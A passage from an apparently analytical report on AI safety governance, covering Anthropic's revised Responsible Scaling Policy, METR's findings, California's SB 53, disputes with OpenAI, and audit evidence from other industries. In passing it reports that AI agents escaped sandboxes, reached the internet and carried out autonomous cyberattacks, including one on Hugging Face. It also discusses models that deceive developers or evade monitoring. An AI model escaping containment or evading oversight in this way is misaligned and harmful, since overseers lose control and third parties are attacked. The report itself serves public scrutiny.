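The third test, comparison with other leaders, is inconclusive. Devin Kim alleges that xAI fired him for complaining about safety, and the Future of Life Institute criticized Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, so OpenAI is not the only company with such disputes. Altman was chief executive both when OpenAI used the restrictive exit agreements and when it dropped them, and the change followed exposure in the press. A more useful comparison would be with how OpenAI treated people who mishandled similar information about products. If it only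 warned them, dismissing three safety researchers would look like a response to the researchers' views. If it dismissed them too, its explanation would be much more convincing.

The rival explanations are stronger here than in the earlier cases. The three may simply have broken important rules. OpenAI also had an unusual legal reason to control information that autumn, because California's attorney general had just subpoenaed it. Executives worried about a lawsuit might have punished any unauthorized disclosure more severely than before, whatever they thought of the researchers' opinions on safety.

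## Anthropic's rewritten safety policy

In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew the central promise of its safety policy, which suggests that leaders who stress safety are not enough to make a company stick to such a policy. If they were, one would expect to see it at Anthropic. Seven former OpenAI employees founded the company in 2021 because they thought OpenAI's leaders put commercial growth above safety, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, often warns in public about the dangers of AI, and the company came first on two of the three scorecards.

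### The promise and the first expensive safeguards

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, consisted of if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability, Anthropic would introduce a stricter set of safeguards, which it called an AI Safety Level (ASL). According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organization GovAI, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

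One threshold concerned chemical and biological weapons. In the current wording, a model crosses it if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a weapon that could do catastrophic damage. Such a model needed the third level of safeguards, ASL-3. Some of these safeguards dealt with misuse, mainly through classifiers, which are programs that scan requests and answers and block dangerous ones. The others made the model's weights harder to steal. For example, Anthropic planned in 2024 to require more than one person to authorize access to the weights.

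Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025 without proof that it had to. When announcing the rewritten policy, Anthropic (2026) explained that its models had begun to pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But passing didn't show that the risk was high, and a long laboratory trial was also inconclusive. The company says it applied the safeguards as a precaution in such cases. Executives who wanted to avoid the expense could have pointed to the uncertainty, so this is a real example of enforcement. However, the expense was affordable, as Anthropic described the costs as "reasonable" and gave no figure.

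In the same month, Anthropic narrowed the range of threats that ASL-3 security had to withstand. The standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, but the new version excluded any insider who was sophisticated or worked for a state. Anthropic called the revision minor and recorded it on its website.

Anthropic had handled some earlier shortfalls in a similar way. In October 2024, it disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Few companies report delays that short. Anthropic judged the added risk minimal, and part of its remedy was to loosen the rule by extending the permitted interval between rounds from three months to six, which it said would prevent rushed testing.

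### What changed in February 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on February 24, 2026, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate safeguards | Anthropic would not train or deploy the model | Anthropic must delay only in certain competitive situations |
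| Safeguards for the most dangerous models | Required of Anthropic whatever its rivals did | Recommended for the industry; Anthropic "cannot commit to following them unilaterally" |
| Public list of safety goals | Not required | Required, but the goals are "not hard commitments" |
| Regular reports on overall risk | Not required | Required every three to six months |

Anthropic must now delay in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk of catastrophe, and it must wait until its own precautions are at least as good. Neither condition applies if one careless rival is close behind, which is the situation Anthropic says it is preparing for and the one in which it would lose the most by pausing.

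Anthropic kept the ASL-3 safeguards, which it had already built, and said it would maintain or improve them, but it dropped its unconditional promise about safeguards it did not yet have.

In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Pausing had become largely a matter of executives' judgment. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve if the case for proceeding relies heavily on the risks that other companies already pose. But according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's prospectus, the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. The attitudes of Anthropic's leaders therefore matter more under the new policy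 than under the old one.

### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' replies

Anthropic mainly argued that one company cannot control the total risk. If it stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic could no longer do useful safety research. It added that thresholds were more ambiguous than it had expected and that governments had moved slowly.

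Anthropic also argued that no company could meet some of the higher requirements alone. As an example, it cited a RAND report on protecting model weights, which described the top security level, SL5, as "currently not possible". This example supports the argument less than it seems to, because version 3.0 recommends security roughly equal to SL4, one level lower, for models that greatly accelerate research.

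Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave another reason for changing it. He said it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", as quoted in Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. If crossing a threshold would halt the business, the people who interpret the tests have a strong incentive to conclude that a model hasn't crossed it. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments. But any threshold with serious consequences creates this pressure, and Anthropic reduced it by making the consequences milder.

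Gallagher's article presents the view of the Midas Project, the watchdog that had criticized xAI's draft. Gallagher recalls that Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. Gallagher argues that the policy failed because it bound only Anthropic, not because its requirements were wrong, which is close to Anthropic's own diagnosis. But Gallagher draws a different conclusion, that companies should stop writing the standards that others judge them by, and also objects that Anthropic put its legal commitments in a separate, thinner document.

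### METR's findings on the speed of research

Under the new policy, Anthropic soon had to deal with AI that speeds up AI development. It invited METR to examine its internal data from mid-August to late October 2026 and to interview its staff. METR published two reports on November 5. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks, which software can grade, about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR ruled out growth in computing power as the cause and thought AI's help with research was the most likely explanation.

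The estimate is rough, and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's range as about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. METR also warned that the acceleration might not extend to messier work, and that Anthropic might have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent gain look larger.

Readers can't check most of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That reason makes sense for a company worried about a race, but it would also suit one protecting its commercial secrets. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to disclose that the redactions mattered.

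The second report concerned Anthropic's August risk report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the wording of its public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, which it thought more likely too high than too low, though it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private version's indicators and concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration".

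A factor of 1.97 is nearly the same as 2, but "not yet" could also describe a factor of 1.3. The omission matters because a factor of two was the policy's threshold, and Anthropic promises in the policy that its reports will be "direct, candid, and informative". The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer must approve each report. Confidentiality could justify withholding how Anthropic achieved the speed-up. It is a weaker reason for omitting that the factor might exceed two, although disclosing even that could encourage competitors. Anthropic did not immediately comment when the Associated Press asked about METR's findings.

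METR had raised an earlier objection in May, when it found that the February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report relied on a small, imprecise survey of how people used the model (METR, 2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned toward thinking they had not.

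Anthropic deserves some credit for letting outsiders learn this. Its policy required an outside review only when a heavily redacted report covered models past the threshold, and Anthropic did not say in August that any models had passed it. It seems to have given METR access before it had to.

### A threshold met by expectation

On November 10, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

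The policy defines the threshold as making as much progress in one year as would otherwise take two. It applies when Anthropic observes or expects that pace, but AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the change, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Including expectations is prudent because the research behind faster progress is already finished by the time test scores reveal it, but it also means that outsiders must trust a forecast. The filing did not specify which future models Anthropic had in mind or how much acceleration it expected from them.

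Zinner compared three versions of the filing. On October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterward. On November 2, it added that this had already happened. The November 10 version contained the new determination, and Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Investors can sue a company over a misleading prospectus, which may be why the filing became franker with each revision.

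Once the threshold is met, Anthropic plans to pursue ambitious security projects, record all critical AI development, and use AI to search those records for suspicious behavior by employees or AI systems. It also plans to assess its models' alignment systematically and publish its findings, subject to outside review. None of these plans requires it to stop training until the work is done. The earlier policy also had a threshold for dramatic acceleration of AI development, but crossing it would have required Anthropic to have the matching safeguards ready or pause. The two thresholds were worded differently, so the old one might not have applied in November. But if it had, Anthropic would have had to either pause or breach its policy without the February revision.

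### Escaped agents, a resignation and worried staff

The New Voice of Ukraine reports that after the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic disclosed similar autonomous cyberattacks by its own agents. Leadership that stresses safety evidently did not prevent this kind of failure. It is less clear whether anyone broke the policy, because version 3.0 called for comprehensive logging at the automated-research threshold, and Anthropic did not say until November that it had met that threshold.

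In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reports that the New York City Council then asked him to testify at a hearing on AI, and that Anthropic agreed to send a representative. Coxon was objecting to the race to build more powerful systems. A company could follow its safety policy fully and still deserve that criticism, so his resignation is better evidence that he disagreed with Anthropic's direction than that Anthropic broke its policy.

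In November, Axios interviewed more than 20 people familiar with internal discussions at Anthropic and OpenAI. According to The New Voice of Ukraine's summary of the Axios article, researchers and executives disagreed over how fast to proceed. Some interviewees thought people could keep control of much stronger systems, while others wanted to pause the training of new models. Staff accused managers of putting the race ahead of safety. The summary doesn't separate the two companies, so it doesn't show how common these views were at Anthropic.

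Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, had already written publicly in September that there was a nonzero chance of AI destroying humanity within a decade. Later that month, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for slower improvement in AI's abilities and warned that commercial incentives could cause a "race to the bottom". When a chief executive gives a similar warning, staff have some reason to think they can voice concerns, though they may be less sure that doing so will change the schedule.

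### The six-week delay

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first large stage of training, and delaying it was the kind of sacrifice his critics had asked for. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company wanted time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. He said that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision.

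Anthropic also plans to move more than 100 additional engineers to safety work and replace outside components of its software with its own, according to *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026).

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up almost half of a three-month lead. But the only public account of the delay comes from the person who ordered it, and outsiders can't tell whether the training would have started on time anyway. OpenAI said within hours that it had taken a similar step, so Anthropic may have lost little ground to its closest rival.

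Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, called the essay a step in the right direction but said it didn't go far enough. He wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible and governments to negotiate an international slowdown, because he expects that making the risk very small would take many years. Amodei considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable. Both may care a great deal about safety, which is one reason a leader's concern doesn't determine what a company will do.

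Amodei presented the delay as a new decision to hold the company to a higher standard, not as something its policy required. The delay is good evidence of what Anthropic's leaders will give up voluntarily, but it provides little evidence about whether a written rule could make them give up more.

### Competition or attitudes

Leaders' attitudes are a poor explanation for the revision, because Anthropic's leaders stressed safety before they made the promise, when they withdrew it and afterward. The models' distance from the higher thresholds, however, did change. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Gallagher.

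The similar retreats at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, under different leaders, point the same way.

The evidence that Anthropic would accept losses for safety is mixed. It paid for ASL-3 safeguards and later delayed a training run. *Anthropic's AI safety paradox* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company also withheld its most powerful model from the public for a time before releasing it. Its leaders were willing to accept these limited losses but not an open-ended pause. Before the most expensive safeguards came due, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, so nobody knows whether it would have kept that promise.

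Competition doesn't fully explain the revision either. Anthropic already had rivals when it made the promise in 2023, and its leaders could have responded to them in other ways. If the company could tolerate a six-week delay in November, it could have written a delay of limited length into the policy in February. Its leaders chose discretion over a smaller but firm commitment.

Judged by what they said and funded before the policy was rewritten, Anthropic's leaders cared more about safety than most. Someone who believes leadership is enough could still reply that they must not have cared enough, but if every weakened policy is taken as proof of insincerity, no case could count against that belief. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risks depend on both the people who build AI and "the societies that govern it".

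### Changing a rule and breaking it

xAI offers a useful contrast. According to Gallagher, a week after setting its 50% limit for dishonesty on the MASK test, the company released Grok Code Fast 1 with a score of 71.9%, arguing that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Anthropic published its new text, gave its reasons and kept the old versions available.

Openly revising a policy is better in some ways than keeping it and ignoring it. Employees don't learn that they can ignore written rules, and investors, lawmakers and rivals know what the company now promises. Open revision may also reduce the temptation Karnofsky described to keep a strict rule on paper while interpreting the evidence so that it never applies. That would be a form of decoupling, and outsiders would find it much harder to see than an open revision.

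But critics can still judge a company by a rule it has broken. They could compare xAI's score with xAI's own limit because the limit was still in place. Once a company revises the rule, the same conduct complies. A company that loosens each rule shortly before it would have to obey it can comply perfectly with a policy that provides no protection.

The timing of a policy change helps to distinguish an honest correction from an escape from the rules. On February 10, 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic determined that its latest model had not crossed an existing threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised. The company therefore changed the policy before it had found a breach, but when it had good reason to expect that the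 old rules would soon become burdensome.

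## California's law binding developers to their own policies

When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, California law already required large AI developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. A developer may still change its framework, but the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires it to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The law doesn't require advance notice, so a company could apparently loosen a rule and tell the public almost a month later.

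### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply to large developers, whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework has to describe the company's approach to ten subjects:

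- using national, international and industry standards
- setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and testing whether a model crosses them
- applying safeguards based on the results
- reviewing the tests and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company
- having outsiders assess risks and safeguards
- updating the framework
- protecting unreleased model weights
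- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
- making sure, through internal governance, that staff carry out these processes
- managing risks from the company's own use of its models, including models that get around oversight

California requires a developer's framework to cover certain subjects but leaves the content to the developer. For example, the framework must include thresholds, but the developer sets them.

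A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model that helps with weapons of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or certain crimes without supervision, or evades control. Grok's sexualized images and the romantic chats that Meta's standards allowed with children fall outside this definition, so SB 53 would not have helped in either case.

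When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a transparency report that summarizes its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. It may redact trade secrets and some other sensitive information if it explains why. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether a large developer is following its framework, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

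Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. But the definition of an incident is narrow. Losing control of a model counts only if someone dies or is injured. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring also counts, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

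The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 did not cover the attack and that Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called this a mistake. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI, which had originally opposed the law, asked California in August to strengthen it.

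Only the attorney general can seek SB 53's civil penalty, which applies only to large developers and is at most $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Employees can sue over the law's whistleblower protections. Smaller developers of frontier models must also report incidents and avoid misleading statements, but the law sets no fine if they fail to.

### The first allegation against OpenAI

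In February 2026, about a month after SB 53 took effect, The Midas Project, the watchdog that had criticized xAI's draft framework, accused OpenAI of violating the law. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it rated "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The watchdog said that this rating required special safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

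OpenAI replied that it needed the extra safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the model's safety report. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous.

Even if the wording was unclear, OpenAI decided what it meant in the report on the model that the decision affected. The company also acknowledged that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relied instead on substitute tests and its own experts' judgment. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for autonomous work. Outsiders could therefore do little to settle the dispute, and the attorney general's office would neither confirm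 nor deny that it was investigating.

In July, the watchdog's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that the models that attacked Hugging Face seemed to have reached "Critical", the Preparedness Framework's highest level. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about this and called the incident unprecedented.

### A new framework and missing risk tiers

By then OpenAI had a second framework. On May 28, OpenAI (2026) announced the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company's practices meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union. In it, OpenAI designates the document as its framework under SB 53. The company kept the Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including practices that go beyond the law.

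A promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework may therefore no longer bind OpenAI under SB 53. A prosecutor could dispute this, because the law defines a framework broadly, as a developer's documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk.

The new framework has four risk categories: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Most categories have three tiers. A model reaches the third tier for loss of control, for example, if it outperforms the best human experts at most complex projects and monitoring cannot reliably rule out that it is evading control.

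In September, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 at least three times. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had published no tiers for the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July, or GPT-6 Astra in September. The article says OpenAI had committed to giving each new model a tier in all four categories, but OpenAI's actual wording is weaker.

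| Question | What OpenAI wrote | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Does OpenAI assign tiers? | It uses them "where appropriate and practicable" | Yes, with room for exceptions |
| Does it do so in all four categories? | It defined none for manipulation and called most loss-of-control tiers "exploratory" | Three at most |
| Do tiers affect decisions? | "we review the risk tiers for each systemic risk category" before accepting a risk | Yes |
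| Does it publish them? | It publishes "details of these assessments" when a model launches | Not explicitly |

OpenAI may have assigned the tiers and kept them private, which the framework seems to allow.

The watchdog has a better argument under SB 53 than under the framework. The transparency report must summarize the results of the developer's assessments under its framework. If a tier is one of those results, leaving it out could violate the law even though OpenAI never promised to publish it.

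OpenAI could answer that it reported the same results in other terms. This is plausible for two categories. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates all three GPT-5.6 models "High" for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risk, and the company later rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity. That answer is harder to defend for loss of control. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks only three areas, and the third, AI self-improvement, covers just part of that category. A self-improvement rating doesn't measure whether a model can evade monitoring.

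OpenAI told Forlini that it was "confident" it complied with SB 53. It said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and the newer document explained how its practices fit specific legal requirements. OpenAI did not say in this reply whether it had assigned the tiers at all. The framework's wording gives little support to the complaint that OpenAI published no tiers, but the complaint that it published no assessment of loss of control is stronger, especially since its agents had escaped from a test in July.

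### Why California's lawsuit is not an SB 53 case

California does not appear to have brought a claim under SB 53 itself. Barmann (2026) reported in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* that the state's November suit against OpenAI has two grounds, public nuisance and California's Unfair Competition Law. The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful business practices, so the state could try to use a violation of SB 53 as the unlawful act. But the California Attorney General does not mention SB 53 in the opening paragraphs of the complaint.

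More cases may follow. In September, the California Department of Justice said it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California laws (*Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026).

| | SB 53 | Unfair Competition Law | Public nuisance |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the state must show | The developer broke its framework, failed to publish or report something required, or misled people about risk | A business practice was unlawful, unfair or deceptive | The company's conduct harms or endangers the public at large |
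| Role of the company's policy | It is the standard | It may show that public assurances were false | It may show that the company knew of the danger |
| What the state could obtain | Up to $1 million per violation | Penalties and a court order | A court order to end the danger |

At the press conference that Barmann covered, Attorney General Rob Bonta described a general duty not to "build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards". That duty applies regardless of what a company has promised. To win an SB 53 claim about OpenAI's framework, however, Bonta's office would have to identify a particular commitment and prove that OpenAI broke it.

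OpenAI may have violated a sentence in its May 2026 framework: "Model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default." Egress is traffic leaving a network, and in July OpenAI's agents reached the internet from their sandboxes. But OpenAI could reply that the restrictions existed and the agents got around them. It could also point out that the framework covers released models but only some risks from internal ones, and that the model that did most of the damage was a research prototype. The state may find it easier to prove that the tests were dangerous than that they violated this sentence.

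An advantage of an SB 53 claim is that the state would not need to show that anyone was harmed, because a missing report is enough. But the law's penalty section provides only for fines, and Bonta also wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it tests its models.

### What a $1 million fine is worth

An example with invented figures shows how little the fine alone can deter. Suppose a company's framework requires a safety test that would delay a launch by a week and cost the company $20 million in profit. If the company skips the test, there is a 10% chance that the state finds out, sues and wins the maximum fine for one violation.

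A 10% chance of a $1 million fine gives an expected penalty of $100,000. The gain from launching early is 200 times as large. Even if the state were certain to win, the fine would be only a twentieth of the gain.

The law doesn't specify how to count violations. If OpenAI's three releases count as three violations, it could owe at most $3 million. Counting each missing tier separately, in the three categories that have tiers, would raise the limit to $9 million. That would still be small for a leading developer. Even a company at SB 53's revenue threshold for large developers, $500 million a year, takes in $1 million about every 18 hours. Unlike Ofcom's maximum fine for X, the cap doesn't rise with revenue.

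A company would lose more than the fine, however. Suppose a court ruling against the company in the example would also cost it $150 million in lost business and legal fees. At a 10% chance of being caught, the expected loss is $15.1 million, which is still less than the gain from launching early. At 15%, the expected loss is about $22.7 million, and skipping the test no longer pays. In this example, better detection changes the company's decision, and the fine itself has little effect.

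Some executives will obey the law regardless of the fine, and a safety team can now tell them that skipping a required test is illegal as well as unwise. But because the fine is so small, compliance with SB 53 depends heavily on whether leaders mind breaking the law or fear the publicity.

The law has so far been a poor test of whether penalties improve enforcement when leaders stay the same, because it is less than a year old and the state has not yet imposed a fine. It did prompt xAI and OpenAI to publish documents written to comply with it.

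### The incentive to promise little

Critics can object that SB 53 punishes a company for breaking a specific promise but lets it make vague ones. OpenAI wrote in its now-binding framework that it "may solicit" advice from outside experts and that it adopts "appropriate" safeguards, and either statement would be hard to violate. Loose wording also lets a company accused of breaking a rule argue that the rule meant something else, as the February dispute shows.

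OpenAI and Anthropic also each put their legal commitments in a separate document, which lets a company describe ambitious practices in one place and accept liability for less in another. That may be one reason for the separation, but there are innocent reasons too. OpenAI's document had to satisfy European rules as well as California's, and a company may want to change its experimental methods without revising a legal document each time.

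Published promises give outsiders something to test, which is the best reply to the objection. The Midas Project noticed the missing tiers without a leak or subpoena, by comparing OpenAI's framework with the reports on its models. In 2025, xAI missed its own deadline for a framework without violating SB 53, which was not yet in force. Now a large developer breaks the law if it publishes no framework or skips one of the ten subjects, and vague wording doesn't excuse a false claim about safety.

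This reply works better for promises that outsiders can check. Anyone can see whether a company published a report, but not whether its staff finished a test or assigned a tier in private. California could narrow this gap by requiring developers to publish how each model rated against every threshold in their frameworks, though companies would still choose the thresholds and could choose easy ones.

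SB 53 also makes a framework's wording harder to interpret as a leadership signal. Lawyers may now warn an executive who wants a strict rule that writing it down creates a liability, and the executive may decide to enforce the rule without publishing it. A cautiously worded framework could therefore come from that company or from one whose leaders intend to do little.

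## What auditors, inspectors and insiders can detect

An outsider who wants to know whether a company's staff finished a safety test has to rely on someone with access, such as an auditor the company hired, a government inspector, or an employee who is willing to talk. Researchers have studied what such people find in other industries, under rules on pollution, injuries and fraud.

### Auditors who need the client's business

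Since 1996, highly polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its auditor, who took pollution readings in three seasons and sent them to the state regulator. The rules barred an audit firm from working for the same plant for more than three years in a row and allowed the regulator to decertify anyone who filed false reports. Yet auditors and plants told researchers that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, less than it usually cost to take the readings.

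Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years. They randomly chose about half of 473 plants for it and made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, compared with the average of about 24,000 that other plants paid.
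- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had matched the engineers'.

Near the end of the study, engineers also made surprise visits to plants under the old system, whose auditors did not know that anyone might repeat their readings. The auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the soot and dust from boiler chimneys, but the engineers found that 59% did. The auditors had also reported 73% of the plants as just below the limit, compared with 19% in the engineers' readings. Duflo and colleagues concluded that auditors were making up figures that showed narrow compliance.

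Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed that a plant complied. The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution under the new one, so a better choice of auditors can't explain the result. Plants under the new system also polluted less, especially the dirtiest ones. They had reason to worry about accurate reports, because in the year before the study the regulator had cut off utilities to about one plant in ten.

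The experiment tested the four changes together, so it can't show which mattered most. Plants under both systems also knew when the auditor was coming and could have run their pollution controls just for the visit.

A pollution reading has a correct value that a second engineer can check. But whether a developer has tested a model thoroughly enough is partly a matter of judgment, so an auditor who wanted to please the company could be lenient without writing anything false. A second audit would expose this leniency less clearly than repeat audits exposed the invented pollution readings in Gujarat.

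### Random inspections and the odds of finding a lapse

California's workplace safety regulator picks some workplaces for inspection at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that the regulator could have picked but did not. Levine (2012) told Congress that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced employment, wages or sales.

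Inspections were assigned at random, so the difference is unlikely to come from inspectors choosing unusual firms. An inspector can order an employer to fix a hazard, which most people now checking AI companies cannot do. But an inspector sees only the conditions on the day of the visit and may not learn whether a missing guardrail was an oversight or a manager's decision.

An inspector of AI companies could sample model releases in the same way. Suppose a company skips a required safety step in one release out of ten, and an inspector examines five releases at random. The chance that the company followed the step in all five is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so the inspector finds a lapse about 41% of the time. The inspector would need to examine 29 releases to have a 95% chance of finding at least one lapse.

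These odds hold only if the company can't prepare and the inspector recognizes every lapse. The table shows what happens when one of those conditions isn't met.

| How the inspection works | Chance of finding at least one lapse |
|---|---|
| Five random releases, no warning | 41% |
| Five random releases, with enough warning for the company to repair half of any lapses | 23% |
| The company picks three clean releases and the inspector picks two at random | 19% |
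| The company picks all five and knows which are clean | 0% |
| Five random releases, but the inspector reports only 12% of lapses | 6% |

The 12% in the last row comes from Gujarat, where auditors under the old system reported 7 violations for every 59 that the engineers found.

Inspectors can also improve their odds by examining rushed releases, since lapses are probably more common when staff are in a hurry. Suppose a quarter of releases are rushed, and staff skip the step in 40% of those but never in the others. The overall rate is still one in ten, but an inspector who examines five rushed releases has a 92% chance of finding a lapse. Comparing them with unhurried releases would also help show whether deadlines caused the lapses. The inspector would need the company's internal schedules as well as its test results.

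### Companies that check themselves

The American chemical industry began a program called Responsible Care in 1989, after accidents such as the one that killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, damaged the whole industry's reputation. Members of the main trade association had to adopt more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets. Every year, each company assessed its own progress and submitted the results, signed by its chief executive. The program did not require outside verification, and the association had not expelled any member for falling short.

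In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox compared members with other chemical companies. They used federal records of toxic emissions from 3,606 facilities between 1987 and 1996, weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, and compared each facility with others in the same line of business, adjusting for size. Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members. After the program began, members improved no faster than other companies, and some estimates suggest they improved more slowly. That difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, so the evidence that the program did harm is weak.

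A chief executive's signature on a safety report is a leadership signal, but here it had no visible effect on emissions. At Anthropic too, the chief executive must approve risk reports. METR found that the public version of one understated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Facilities that had promised to police themselves were more likely to do so if regulators closely watched them and their competitors. They were also more likely to follow through if they had made the promise without an explicit threat of penalties, perhaps because companies that volunteer without a threat mean it. Facilities with a poor compliance record were less likely to keep their promise. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation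 can't replace ordinary enforcement.

King later wrote in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that the more successful programs often have third parties check compliance.

### Who can check AI companies

AI companies now face several kinds of external check, with very different powers.

| Check | What it can see | What management can keep from it | Power to compel correction |
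|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators the company invites | Models, plus the records and staff the company offers | Anything it does not offer | None |
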